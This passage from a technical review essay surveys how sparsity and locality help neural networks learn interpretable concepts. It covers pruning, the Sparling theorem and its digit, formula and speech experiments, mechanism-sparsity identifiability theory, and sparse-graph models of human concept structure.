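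In this model, therefore, sufficiently negative excess kurtosis in the pixel values causes neurons to become local. In simulations with two families of data, neurons became local when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and stayed spread out when it was positive. For data made of +1 and −1, the equation correctly predicted the final position of the neuron's field in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units followed the same pattern, although some units stayed wave-like when the second layer was trained too.

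Sparse data have the opposite property. Their values are mostly near zero with a few large exceptions, which gives them positive excess kurtosis. On data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, ICA learned local filters, but the theory predicts that the neuron would not, so the neuron is not doing a form of sparse coding. Lufkin and colleagues attribute the difference to ICA's objective, which rewards any departure from a Gaussian distribution.

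Non-Gaussian data is not enough either. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the neuron learns only waves from elliptical data, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. In one of their examples, the data was so heavy-tailed that the neuron's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, but the weights still formed a wave.

This theory explains less than the sparse-coding experiments did. The fields it produces are local but have no preferred angle, so they are not edge detectors. Lufkin and colleagues did not test it on natural images, and Ingrosso and Goldt also used only synthetic data. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop convolution-like structure by themselves, and that earlier researchers needed pruning or special penalties to get it.

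### Local fields from sparse weights

One such penalty is β-LASSO, from *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020). It puts an L1 penalty on the weights instead of the activations, and after every training step it sets to zero any weight smaller than a threshold. Neyshabur applied it to a network with a very wide, fully connected first layer and compared the result with two networks whose first layer had small windows built in. The comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

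| First layer | Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ordinary | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |
| Local windows, separate weights | ordinary | 85.86% |
| Local windows, shared weights (convolution) | ordinary | 87.05% |

With β-LASSO, the first-layer units kept connections only within small neighbourhoods. They used only scattered pixels within those neighbourhoods, presumably because adjacent pixels carry much the same information. The layer had fewer nonzero weights than the version with built-in windows and separate weights.

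Like the fully connected network in the shuffled-pixel thought experiment, β-LASSO has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Its penalty only favours having few connections, so the locality must come from the correlations in the photographs. Neyshabur found a trace of this locality even after ordinary training, which produced dense filters with similar weights at neighbouring pixels. Adding the penalty raised accuracy by more than six percentage points, so it did more than make these filters look cleaner.

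Pruning gives a similar result without a penalty. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the remaining ones to values from early in training, and repeats. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) found in *Sifting out the features by pruning* that the method leaves fully connected image classifiers with local first-layer features much like those of convolutional networks. The next layer also tends to combine features that are similar and close together.

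In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why by pruning networks trained on ImageNet32, a set of shrunken photographs. They removed 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, which left about 2.8%. The surviving connections were clearly local. When they repeated the procedure on Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations as the photographs, they found no local fields. Thus, at least for pruned networks, Ingrosso and Goldt's control gives the same result with statistics taken from real photographs.

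In a second control, deleting weights at random to the same level of sparsity did not produce local fields. Deleting the smallest weights all at once produced noisier fields than deleting them in rounds. So having few connections is not enough, and the choice of which ones to delete has to depend on what the network has learned from the data.

Redman and colleagues also measured how each weight affected the kurtosis of its unit's summed input. On average, removing the weights deleted in a given round made the sum less Gaussian. Removing weights that survived until later rounds would have made it more Gaussian, until just before they were deleted. They suggest a feedback loop in which more local receptive fields pick up more of the non-Gaussian structure in images, which makes the fields more local.

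Redman and colleagues point out an apparent conflict with the theory of Lufkin and colleagues. The theory calls for kurtosis below 3, but kurtosis in the pruned networks was above 3. The results may still be compatible, because the theory concerns the values of single pixels, while Redman and colleagues measured the summed input to a unit. The elliptical example shows that the kurtosis of this sum does not determine whether a neuron becomes local. However, nobody has shown that the one-neuron theory explains networks trained on photographs.

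### What sparsity contributed

Olshausen and Field's experiment shows that a preference for sparsity was enough to produce edge detectors from photographs, in a model that rebuilds each image patch as a weighted sum of learned features. This worked only because a patch of a photograph can be built from a few edges; when the model was trained on gratings instead, the features it learned were gratings.

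Networks did not need an explicit preference for sparsity to learn edge detectors. Graham points out in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that early convolutional networks such as LeNet, which learned from labelled images before 1996, already tended to develop filters like those of sparse coding. But these networks were built so that each filter saw only a small window of the image, so they don't show that edge detectors appear when both the sparsity and locality priors are absent. The evidence here that local fields can form with neither prior comes from synthetic images. In fully connected networks trained on photographs, clearly local fields appeared only after researchers had penalised or pruned the weights.

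Graham, who is writing a book on sparseness with Field, draws a different lesson from the early networks. He thinks almost any system that learns from natural data becomes sparse, even if nobody optimises it for sparseness, because the environment itself is sparse. He may be right, but then sparse activity is a result of learning, and finding it in a network would not be evidence that a preference for sparsity produced the network's features. His argument is hard to distinguish from the view that the features come from the data.

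Edges are also easy to detect, since a single weighted sum of pixels is enough. An edge detector still counts as a concept in the sense used here, because people can name an edge. Faces are harder because they appear at many sizes and angles, and the best single template in Le and colleagues' tests was right only 74% of the time. Olshausen and Field left open whether their approach could explain the later, highly nonlinear stages of vision. The face unit is the clearest sign in these experiments that unlabelled images can yield a detector for a whole object, but no one trained that network without its sparsity penalty.

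## When do sparsity and locality together provably recover a hidden concept?

Le and colleagues found a face detector in a network with both local windows and a sparsity penalty, but no theory explained why the two should produce such a unit. *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) proves a theorem for a simpler kind of task, where the answer depends on a few small patterns in the input, called motifs. If a network gets the answers right by first computing a map of motifs, and this map is local and exactly as sparse as the true one, then the map must be nearly right too. The first version of the paper stated this only as a hypothesis, and the proof appears in the version published at ICLR in 2026.

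### The hidden map

Their main test case, DigitCircle, uses noisy 100 × 100 pixel images, each with three to six different digits in a rough circle. The output is the list of digits read counterclockwise from the smallest, such as 072634. The training data contain only the images and lists, not where each digit is or which pixels belong to it.

Gupta and colleagues assume that the true process has two steps: a function g* turns the input into a map of the motifs, and a function h* turns the map into the output. In DigitCircle, the map has ten channels, one per digit. Each channel has an entry for every pixel, which is 1 if that digit is at that position and 0 otherwise. The network has two corresponding parts, ĝ and ĥ, and training adjusts both until their combined output is right. The theorem concerns whether ĝ then agrees with g*.

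The images contain 4.5 digits on average and the map has 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 entries, so the true density, δ*, is 4.5 in 100,000. The theorem requires ĝ to have the same average density over the data and to be local, meaning that its entries at each position depend only on a small window around that position. For DigitCircle, the window is 17 × 17 pixels.

Neither sparsity nor locality would be enough alone. A local ĝ with no limit on density could pass the pixels on almost unchanged, with ĥ doing all the recognition. If ĝ were sparse but had no limit on its window, it could solve the task itself. DigitCircle has only 32,748 possible outputs, so ĝ could reserve one map entry for each, mark the entry for the right answer, and scatter meaningless marks over the unused entries to reach the required density. In both cases the outputs would be right, but the map would not show where the digits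 are.

### The theorem

Let E be the end-to-end error, the share of inputs for which the output is not exactly right. To define the motif error, E_m, Gupta and colleagues draw a cell around each true motif. The cell contains every position whose window overlaps the motif's window, so it is 33 × 33 pixels in DigitCircle. A motif counts as found if its cell contains exactly one mark and that mark is in the right channel. E_m is 1 minus the ratio of the average number of motifs found to the average number of motifs or of marks, whichever is larger. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so the definition uses the assignment of channels to digits that gives the lowest error.

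The theorem states that, under three conditions on the data, for every local ĝ with density δ*, every ĥ and every ε > 0,

if E < ε, then E_m < kε.

If a network's outputs are always right, its map is therefore always right too. The result covers deep nonlinear networks because it doesn't restrict the form of ĥ or what ĝ computes inside its window, whereas Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies only to data that are weighted sums. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because here the network learns from outputs as well as inputs.

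The constant in the proof is

k = 16a²bn(n − 1)/(Nα²).

Here n is the number of kinds of motif, N is the average number of motifs per input, a is the average number of the most common kind per input, and b is the number of positions in a cell. The quantity α measures how often single motifs matter to the output, and Gupta and colleagues put it above 0.25 for DigitCircle. With n = 10, N = 4.5, a = 0.45, b = 1,089 and α = 0.25, k is about 1.1 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the network gets fewer than about one image in a million wrong. In the first version's experiments, about 2.6% of outputs were wrong. The theorem explains why recovery is possible, but the evidence that any of the trained networks learned the right map is experimental, because their error rates were too high for the guarantee to cover them.

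### Three conditions, and what happens without them

The non-overlapping condition requires that the cells of two motifs never overlap. Suppose images could show two letters side by side, each A or B, and the output is the pair. One window could then cover both letters, so ĝ could mark the left letter in its proper channel and use the right-hand mark to record whether the two letters are the same. The density would be right and ĥ could still recover both letters, but the second mark would mean "same" or "different", much like the output fibre in Barlow's example that fires when its two inputs differ.

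In DigitCircle, this condition requires any two digits to be at least 33 pixels apart horizontally or vertically, in an image 100 pixels wide. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this technically excludes some of their own test cases. They require this gap because a digit might be recognisable from a single pixel in the corner of its window, and ĝ could then mark it as far as 16 pixels from its centre. They expect a weaker condition to suffice if it rules out such one-pixel clues.

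Motif-sufficiency requires that the motifs contain everything the output depends on, that the pixels of each motif be independent of where the other motifs are, and that the background have the same statistics everywhere. To see why the background matters, suppose that one digit always appears on the left of the image and that the output ignores it. On a uniform background, a local ĝ cannot distinguish this digit from the others, so it will mark this one too. If the background is darker on the left, ĝ can skip any digit on the darker background, and the outputs will still be correct even though the map is missing a digit.

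Motif-necessity requires the output to depend on every kind of motif at least some of the time. Deleting one motif from a pattern, or changing it into another kind, must sometimes give a pattern that also occurs in the data and has a different output. The proof pairs each original pattern with its changed version, without using any pattern more often than its probability allows. α is the share of the data that can be paired this way for every kind of change.

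The limit on reusing patterns excludes cases like this one. Suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 images contain a 7 and have the output "A", while the remaining one is empty and has the output "B". A network could leave every 7 unmarked, put its marks elsewhere and always output "A". Its output would be wrong for one image in 10,000, but its map would be wrong for almost all of them. Here α is only 0.0001, because the rare empty images can be paired with very few of the others, so k is very large and the theorem gives no guarantee.

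### How errors in the map reach the output

The proof shows that if the map is often wrong, the output must sometimes be wrong too. Because ĝ makes as many marks as there are motifs, every mark on empty background, and every second mark on the same digit, leaves another digit unmarked. A map with many errors must therefore either miss some kind of digit often or use one channel for two kinds. This argument requires the exact density, because a ĝ with marks to spare could make extra ones without missing any digit.

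Locality means that ĝ takes only the window as input, and motif-sufficiency means that the pixels in the window carry no information about the rest of the image. ĝ therefore misses a 3 at the same rate wherever 3s appear, so its errors cannot be concentrated in images where the 3 makes no difference.

Finally, by motif-necessity, some pairs of images differ by one digit and have different outputs. When ĝ misses that digit, ĥ receives the same map for both images, so its output is wrong for at least one of them. If ĝ misses a kind of digit with probability κ, the end-to-end error is at least ακ/2. With α = 0.25, missing 3s a tenth of the time would make at least 1.25% of the outputs wrong, which is easy to detect.

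Confusion between two kinds of digit is harder to detect. If ĝ marks both 3s and 5s in one channel, ĥ might still tell them apart by where each mark falls. In the extreme case, if all digits lay on a grid, ĝ could use a single channel for all of them and encode which digit it was by how far it moved the mark off the grid. Motif-necessity excludes this by requiring that the pairs still exist when the digits shift. But the proof can use only the cases in which both kinds of digit receive a mark at the same place in the cell, and with 1,089 possible places this weakens the guarantee about a thousandfold. The last step also uses a limit on false alarms n times tighter than the one established earlier in the proof. Fixing this would make k about n times larger but would not change the form of the theorem.

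### Reaching the right density

The theorem doesn't say how to train such a network. The method, which is also called Sparling, places a threshold t at the end of ĝ. It subtracts t from every activation and sets negative results to zero. After each batch of images, training updates the threshold by

new t = 0.9 × old t + 0.1 × q,

where q is the value that only a fraction δ of the activations in the batch exceed. Each channel has its own threshold, so all channels end up equally dense. For ten DigitCircle images at the true density, each channel has 100,000 activations, of which about 4.5 stay above zero.

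Networks that start at this density learn almost nothing, because nearly every activation is zero and provides no signal for training. Sparling therefore starts with a dense map and gradually makes it sparser. After every 200,000 training examples, it measures accuracy on separate validation images. If the accuracy is above a target, it multiplies δ by 0.75 and makes the current accuracy the new target. Otherwise, it keeps δ the same and lets the target fall by about two percentage points between checks. Going from a density of 1 to the true density of DigitCircle takes about 35 cuts. When Gupta and colleagues began at the final density instead, the output error (the share of symbols that someone would have to edit to correct the list) was 68%.

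They also compared Sparling with an L1 penalty on the activations of the same network.

| Method | Density of map | Output error | Marks on no digit | Digits marked in the wrong channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, strength 0.1 | 37% | 0.68% | 99.99% | 50.3% |
| L1, strength 1 | 4.6% | 2.85% | 99.90% | 47.8% |
| L1, strength 2 | 0.021% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 45.7% |
| Sparling | 0.005% | 0.74% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

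The last column considers only the strongest mark on each digit. With the weakest L1 penalty, the network had the same local windows as Sparling and gave equally accurate outputs, but it marked about half the digits in the wrong channel. Random marks would be wrong about 88% of the time, so its map had some relation to the digits, but a person could not rely on it. In this architecture, local windows and a well-learned task did not produce a readable map without extreme sparsity. The L1 penalty could not supply that sparsity, because the network stopped learning the task when the penalty was strong enough to bring the density near the true value.

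Even a small excess of marks increases errors. Confusion between digits fell steeply as training made the maps sparser, and it was often much higher at two or three times the final density than at the end. In the first version's experiments on DigitCircle, eight of nine networks had motif errors below 1% at 1.1 times the true density, but errors were substantially higher at 1.5 times.

The theorem treats every entry of the map as 0 or 1, while the trained networks keep the strength of each activation. Gupta and colleagues found that rounding the strengths to 16 levels caused almost no loss of accuracy. That still allows up to four bits per mark, which would be enough to encode which of ten digits it stands for. The low confusion rate shows that the DigitCircle networks used separate channels anyway.

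### Results on digits, formulas and speech

The researchers tested the method on two more synthetic tasks. In LaTeX-OCR, the network converts an image of a formula, with symbols of varying sizes, into the code that typesets it. This network has 32 channels and a 65 × 65 pixel window. In AudioMNISTSequence, the network converts a noisy recording of five to ten spoken digits into a list of those digits. The researchers trained it on 51 speakers and tested it on nine others.

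They trained nine networks for each task. Motif errors averaged below 10% on all three tasks, except for missed symbols in LaTeX-OCR. For comparison, they trained other networks directly on labelled examples of single motifs and tested both kinds of network on such examples. For speech, the table gives errors on the new speakers.

| Task | Error without motif labels | Error with motif labels | Edits with the expected effect |
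|---|---|---|---|
| DigitCircle | 1.24% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| LaTeX-OCR | 6.55% | 0.12% | 86.1% |
| AudioMNISTSequence | 8.01% | 4.28% | 93.4% |

Labels still help a lot, but the comparison overstates their benefit on the two image tasks, where the labelled networks were in effect tested on their training data. On unfamiliar voices, the network without motif labels made less than twice as many errors as the one with them.

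The last column reports an intervention, the strongest of the three tests of emergence. The researchers took 1,000 examples that a network had answered correctly, changed every motif of one kind in the map to another kind, and ran ĥ on the edited map. An edit counted as successful only if the whole output was as expected. Changing the 3s to 2s in the map, for example, had to change the 3s to 2s in the output and nothing else. The researchers suspect that LaTeX-OCR did worse because some symbols have separate channels for large and small versions, and an edit could pick the wrong one. The high success rates show that the networks used the marks in the way their labels suggest.

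Sparling tended to make more errors than the same network without the sparsity limit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the threshold makes the network classify each site as a motif or not, whereas a weak activation could have represented uncertainty. To test this, they froze ĝ, removed the threshold and trained ĥ further. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, so ĝ had learned enough to solve the task. However, without the threshold, ĥ receives a dense map again, so the more accurate network is harder to interpret.

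### Unneeded symbols and RNA splicing

The symbols that the LaTeX-OCR networks missed were mostly fraction bars, parentheses and plus signs. In the network the researchers examined most closely, no channel marked the fraction bar, and channels marked parentheses only some of the time. In the generated formulas, ĥ could infer these symbols from the others, so motif-necessity failed for them. Although a fraction bar is easy to see and has a name, being local and rare was not enough to make it emerge as a concept when the network could do the task without detecting it.

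RNA splicing is a harder case, and work on it led to the theorem. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA and cuts out some stretches of it. Certain proteins influence where the cuts fall by binding to short sequences in the RNA, and these binding sites are the motifs. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, trained a network that first reduces the sequence to a sparse map of binding sites, then predicts the cuts from that map. The map began with laboratory models of 79 proteins. Training could choose only among the sites these models ranked highest, up to twice as many as the final map would keep. The final map had a density of 0.18%.

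Letting training adjust the sites raised the share of correctly predicted cuts from 65.3% to 78.6%. Networks of the same form that learned the binding sites only from laboratory data reached 64.1%, so the gain came from learning on the splicing task and not from a more flexible model. The adjusted sites also agreed better with measurements, not used in training, of where 18 of the proteins bind in living cells. This improvement was about half that of models trained directly on the measurements in the stretches that the cell keeps, and about a tenth in the stretches it cuts out. The network with adjusted sites predicted the cuts less accurately than SpliceAI, a network with no map of binding sites.

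*Sparling* tests splicing again without the laboratory models. Binding sites can overlap, and the sequence at one site depends on what surrounds it, so the non-overlapping and motif-sufficiency conditions both fail. The network predicted the cuts reasonably well, but its map was much worse than on the synthetic tasks. The map was better than a randomised one at assigning sites to the right protein, but it missed more sites, apparently because the network placed several marks on the same site. Splicing is also the only one of the four tasks whose output doesn't name the motifs. In DigitCircle, for example, the output lists the digits in order, so the network has to discover only what each digit looks like and where it is.

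### How far the result reaches

Applying the theorem requires finding the true density without seeing the true map. Gupta and colleagues rely on the thinning schedule to do this, but they reported DigitCircle results at 1.1 times a density they knew in advance. A drop in accuracy should signal that the map has too few marks to cover every motif, but accuracy declines throughout the thinning, so the right place to stop may be hard to see. They also found that, among networks trained from different random starting points, those with more accurate outputs confused fewer digits, so it helps to train several and keep the most accurate.

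The equal density of the channels gives the network another hint, which the theorem doesn't mention. It suits DigitCircle, where every digit is equally common, but outside synthetic tasks, concepts differ widely in how often they occur. When the researchers used one threshold for all channels, some channels came to mark several digits, and confusion rose substantially.

An earlier theorem requires neither an exact density nor a ban on overlap. In *Geometry and Symmetry in Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2019) consider a long signal made by adding up shifted and scaled copies of one short pattern. From this signal alone, with no outputs to learn from, their method recovers both the pattern and the places where it occurs, apart from an overall shift and a change of scale or sign. The density may lie anywhere within a range. If a pattern of length p barely resembles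 shifted copies of itself, about √p copies may overlap within a stretch of that length, or about ten when p = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that their algorithm finds the solution, whereas *Sparling* has no such guarantee. But they allow only one pattern, its shape must never vary, and the copies must simply add up. Handwritten and spoken 3s vary from one to the next, so the theorem would not cover even DigitCircle's audio counterpart.

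Both theorems require concepts that occur at particular places in the input. Some concepts in text do, such as an open bracket or a person's name, but many others, such as a passage's topic or tone, have no single position. A map that marked the topic once per passage would have to place it arbitrarily, and a map that marked it at every token (a word or piece of a word) would not be sparse. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds this difference between concepts into its method for analysing language models by assuming that high-level features stay similar from one token to the next, while low-level features belong to single tokens.

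The independence that motif-sufficiency requires is also rare in language. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a language model's internal representation of a token. The correlations between tokens also change with their position in the text. If ĝ took such representations as input, each window would contain much information about the surrounding text, and the background would not have the same statistics everywhere. ĝ's errors could then depend on context, which the proof has to exclude.

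Concepts that have no location need a different argument, and *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) provides one. It proves, without assuming locality, that training on labelled data can lead to the recovery of individual hidden variables. In one of its two settings, the variables must be sparse, and the measurement matrix that mixes them must satisfy the spark condition from dictionary learning. A separate round of dictionary learning can then extract the variables from the trained network.

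## Can sparse links between hidden variables reveal what the variables are?

Dictionary learning and Sparling both rely on most concepts being absent from any one input. But some hidden variables are always present. In a video of a robot, a ball and a tree, all three objects have a position in every frame, so a preference for few active variables does little to separate the positions. The links between the positions may still be sparse, since the robot can push the ball but neither can move the tree. Another line of theory uses this sparsity in the links, called mechanism sparsity, to identify the hidden variables.

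### Few concepts in each statement

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) observed that a conscious thought involves only a few concepts, yet can be a true or useful statement about the world. "Consciousness" here means only what someone is attending to at a given moment, not subjective experience. In his proposed system, one network turns observations into a large set of hidden variables, an attention mechanism selects a handful of them, and another network scores how well the selection agrees with later observations. Training would then favour hidden variables that support good predictions when only a few are used at a time. For example, it is very hard to predict where each block in a pile will land, but much easier to predict whether the pile will fall off a table.

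Training the attention mechanism only to make accurate predictions would not work, because it would learn to select whatever is trivially predictable. Bengio left open what training objective to use instead, and reported no experiments.

In a revised abstract from December 2019, Bengio added that the proposal is consistent with a joint distribution over concepts that has the form of a sparse factor graph. The 2017 text does not discuss how the concepts depend on one another. A factor graph represents a joint distribution as a product of factors, and it is sparse if each factor involves only a few variables. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, a full table of joint probabilities has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. If the concepts form a chain in which each factor links two neighbours, 19 tables of four entries are enough.

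*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) restricts the sparsity assumption to knowledge of how the world works that people can put into words. It argues that the joint distributions language can conveniently describe should be the sparse ones. This makes the proposal partly a claim about language, because people may name the variables that have few links and leave the others unnamed. The proposal still needs a proof that a network trained to have sparse links would find the right variables.

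### A theorem about variables that change over time

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, gave what they believe is the first such proof. In their model, each moment t has a list of hidden variables zₜ, such as the three positions in the video. The observation, such as a video frame, is

xₜ = f(zₜ) + noise,

where f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Each hidden variable changes at random, with probabilities that depend on some of the past hidden variables and on some of the actions, such as the commands that someone sends to the robot. A graph records these direct influences. Given the past and the actions, the hidden variables at any one moment are independent of each other.

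The learner receives only the frames and the commands, and has to find f, the rules of change and the graph. The impossibility results for independent factors do not apply here, because the earlier frames and the commands provide extra information about each frame.

Training maximises the model's fit to the data minus α times the number of links in its graph. Lachapelle and colleagues make this L0 penalty differentiable by assigning each possible link a probability and training the probabilities.

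The proof has two stages. The first requires the past and the actions to influence the hidden variables in enough different ways. If they do, and the random changes are Gaussian with a fixed variance, any model that fits the data perfectly must have hidden variables that are linear mixtures of the true ones. This leaves an ambiguity much like the rotation problem in factor analysis.

In the second stage, sparsity removes the mixing. If the learned graph has no more links than the true one, the influences along the links vary enough, and the true graph meets one further condition, then the learned graph is correct and each learned variable matches one true variable, apart from order, scale and shift.

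The further condition concerns three kinds of set: the variables that influence a given variable, the variables that it influences, and the variables that a given action moves. For every hidden variable, some of these sets must have only that variable in common. In the video, every object's position depends on its own previous position, so each object influences itself. Nothing else influences the tree, so the set of variables that influence it contains only the tree. The ball influences nothing else, so the set of variables that it influences contains only the ball. The robot is influenced by itself and by the tree, which can block it, and it influences itself and the ball. Only the robot is in both of its sets, so the condition holds for all three objects.

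It always holds if each variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other. Actions alone can also be enough, for example if there are three variables and three actions, and each action moves a different pair of variables.

### Two actions and two variables

A smaller case shows how counting links can rule out a mixture. Suppose the random changes in z₁ and z₂ are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. A model could then replace z₁ and z₂ with their sum u = z₁ + z₂ and difference v = z₁ − z₂ and fit the data equally well, as it could with any rotation of such variables.

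If one action moves only z₁ and another moves only z₂, the true graph has two links. But u and v both contain z₁ and z₂, so each action moves both of them. A model built on u and v needs four links, so the penalty selects z₁ and z₂.

The outcome changes if both actions move both variables:

| What the actions do | Links with z₁ and z₂ | Links with u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Each moves one variable | 2 | 4 |
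| Each moves both, in varying proportions | 4 | 4 |
| One always raises both equally; the other always raises z₁ and lowers z₂ equally | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, the penalty favors neither pair. In the third, it favors the mixtures, because the first action changes only the sum and the second changes only the difference. The theorem excludes the third row by requiring any action that moves two variables to sometimes move them in different proportions, for instance depending on the situation.

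The penalty can also favor mixtures of the true variables when the links run over time. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of the following case. Suppose each variable's next value is 0.5 times its own present value plus 0.3 times the other's, apart from noise. The true graph has four links. The sum becomes 0.8 times its present value and the difference becomes 0.2 times its present value, so a model built on the sum and difference needs only two links. Such mixtures can be meaningful. Physicists describe two coupled pendulums by how far they swing together and how far they swing apart, although neither quantity is the position of a single pendulum.

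Lachapelle and colleagues call linear rules of this kind "too simple" for their theory. In 2021 they conjectured that realistic rules of change are complex enough. That seems plausible for colliding objects, but nobody can check it directly without knowing the hidden variables.

### When only some variables separate

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, worked out what sparsity recovers when the graph does not meet the condition. Their rule for actions is that if some action moves one variable but not a second, the first variable does not depend on the learned counterpart of the second. For example, if the remote control moves only the robot, one learned variable will track the robot alone, but the other two may still mix the positions of all three objects.

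Links over time also separate some variables and leave others mixed. If the robot starts to follow the ball, the two then influence each other, so two learned variables may each combine their positions, while a third still tracks the tree. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien add that sparsity typically can separate an object from the others but cannot recover the axes along which its position is measured. A group of units could then represent the ball's position without any single unit representing its height.

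The 2026 paper extends these results to random changes that need not follow a Gaussian or related distribution. Each fully recovered variable may then differ from a true one by a smooth, invertible function, rather than only by scale and shift. The extension needs stronger assumptions about how much the influences vary. Without actions, for instance, the next state generally has to depend on more than the present one.

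All versions assume that hidden variables never influence each other within a single time step. Lachapelle and colleagues defend this assumption for rapid sampling by arguing that no effect travels faster than light. When observations are widely spaced, the assumption can fail because one object may push another between two frames.

### Sparse links from hidden variables to data

The sparse links can also run from the hidden variables to the observed ones. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* proves theorems for this case, reusing many proof strategies from the 2021 paper on mechanism sparsity. These theorems restrict f, whereas Lachapelle and colleagues restrict how the hidden variables change.

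In the sparse decoding of Moran and co-workers, each observed variable depends on only a few hidden ones. Suppose one hidden variable affects five measurements and a second affects five others, so the true model has ten links. If a model instead used the sum and difference of the hidden variables, each measurement would depend on both, and the model would need 20 links. The reasoning is the same as with the two actions, but it requires neither actions nor observations over time.

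Brady et al. (2023) apply a similar idea to object-centred learning from images, assuming that each pixel depends on one object. If a model mixed the ball's variables with the robot's, the ball's pixels would depend on both groups, which violates the assumption. Mixing the ball's position with its colour would not violate it, because both belong to the same object, so the assumption can help separate objects but not the properties of a single object. It also fails for shadows and reflections, where the colour of one pixel depends on two objects.

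### Tests on simulated data

Lachapelle and colleagues tested mechanism sparsity on simulated data in 2021 and 2026. They generated ten hidden variables, passed them through a random neural network to produce 20 observed numbers, and trained models from five random starting points. For the main score, they paired each true variable with one learned variable and averaged the correlations. A second score measured how well a linear readout of all the learned variables predicted each true one.

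In one of the 2026 tests, actions changed both the averages and the variances of the hidden variables. Without a limit on the number of links, the readout score was 0.97 but the one-to-one score was only 0.70. With the limit, the scores rose to 1.0 and 0.98, and the share of possible links that the model got wrong fell from 80% to 3%. The unrestricted model had captured nearly all the information but mixed the variables together. This fits the view that sparsity reveals what a network has learned anyway. Several other methods also had good readout scores but poor one-to-one scores.

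The researchers also deliberately broke the theorem's assumptions. When the effects of the actions varied too little, the limit still raised the one-to-one score from 0.62 to 0.86. When the influences over time varied too little, it did not help, as the sum-and-difference case would suggest.

As with Sparling, the sparsity had to increase gradually. The 2021 method used a penalty, but the 2022 and 2026 methods set a maximum number of links. The 2026 method started with all links allowed and lowered the maximum over the first 150,000 of 300,000 training steps, which gave the rest of the model time to adjust.

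Evidence from less artificial data is more limited. Lachapelle and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, on single-cell biology and synthetic video, in which models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to new interventions. This suggests that the prior is useful, but it doesn't show that people could name the variables. The 2026 paper still lists single-cell data and video as areas for future work.

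### Trees and rings from sparse graphs

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, compared a preference for sparse graphs with human judgements. Their model takes a table of objects and their features, and searches for the graph S with the highest value of

Σ log P(f | S) − β × (number of links),

where the sum runs over the features f. With β = 6, an extra link is worth adding only if it makes the data more than e⁶, or about 400, times as probable. An earlier model by Kemp and Tenenbaum had to choose from a list of forms, such as trees, rings and grids. The new model has no such list.

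Sparsity is not its only built-in preference. The probability P is higher when linked objects have similar features. The model also attaches each object to exactly one hidden cluster, and draws all other links between clusters. Lake and colleagues applied it to six data sets:

| Data | Graph that the model found |
|---|---|
| 33 animals, 102 features | A tree-like backbone with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals, plus cross-links |
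| 13 US Supreme Court justices, 1,596 cases | Nearly a chain from liberal to conservative |
| 14 colours, rated for similarity | A ring, the familiar colour circle |
| Faces that vary in race and masculinity | Nearly a grid |
| 98 US senators, 696 votes | Two parties, joined only through one Democrat and two Republicans |
| 200 everyday objects, 218 properties | A web with regions for animals, artefacts, food and places |

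The cross-links among the animals are meaningful because they place the aquatic mammals near both the fish and the other mammals, which a strict tree could not do. However, the researchers supplied the animals and colours, so the experiment shows more about how known concepts become organised than about how a network would discover them in pixels or text. The clusters are closer to discovered concepts, since the model forms them without labels.

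The preference for few links can also distort a structure. When Lake and colleagues generated data from a simple chain, none of ten runs recovered it exactly. At each end of the chain, the model merged the last two objects into one cluster, which used fewer links and scored higher than the true graph. Lake and colleagues also had no general procedure for choosing β, and raised it to 18 for the two largest data sets to make the graphs easier to interpret.

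The researchers trained the model on 50 mammals with 85 features, then compared its predictions with people's rankings of the strength of arguments such as "cows and chimps need a certain vitamin, therefore horses need it". With β = 8, the correlation was 0.89 for 36 arguments about horses and 0.91 for 45 arguments about all mammals, roughly as high as for a model restricted to trees.

A second test used nine American cities and arguments about which artefacts lie buried under them. The model learned from maps that people had drawn from memory. With β = 4, its correlations with people's rankings of the arguments ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. It did much better than a tree and somewhat worse than a two-dimensional map. The same general preference worked for both topics, whereas Kemp and Tenenbaum had needed a different form for each.

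But a graph could predict well even when it was hard to read. With β = 1, the mammal graph was hard to interpret, yet its correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. Sparsity made the graph clearer to the researchers but did not consistently make it a better account of how people reason. Murphy and co-workers' comparison of word vectors had a similar result.

Lake and colleagues also describe a neural network by Rogers and McClelland that had no bias towards trees and no explicit graph. It learned which attributes go with which living things, and its internal representations still separated plants from animals, then birds from mammals. Hierarchical organisation can therefore emerge without an explicit preference for sparse graphs, but it is implicit in the connection weights and researchers have to extract it.

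### If concepts interact densely

Mechanism sparsity helps little if real concepts have many direct links. Lachapelle and colleagues tested how much density matters by generating random graphs of links between actions and hidden variables. They gave the model the true number of links, which nobody would know outside a simulation.

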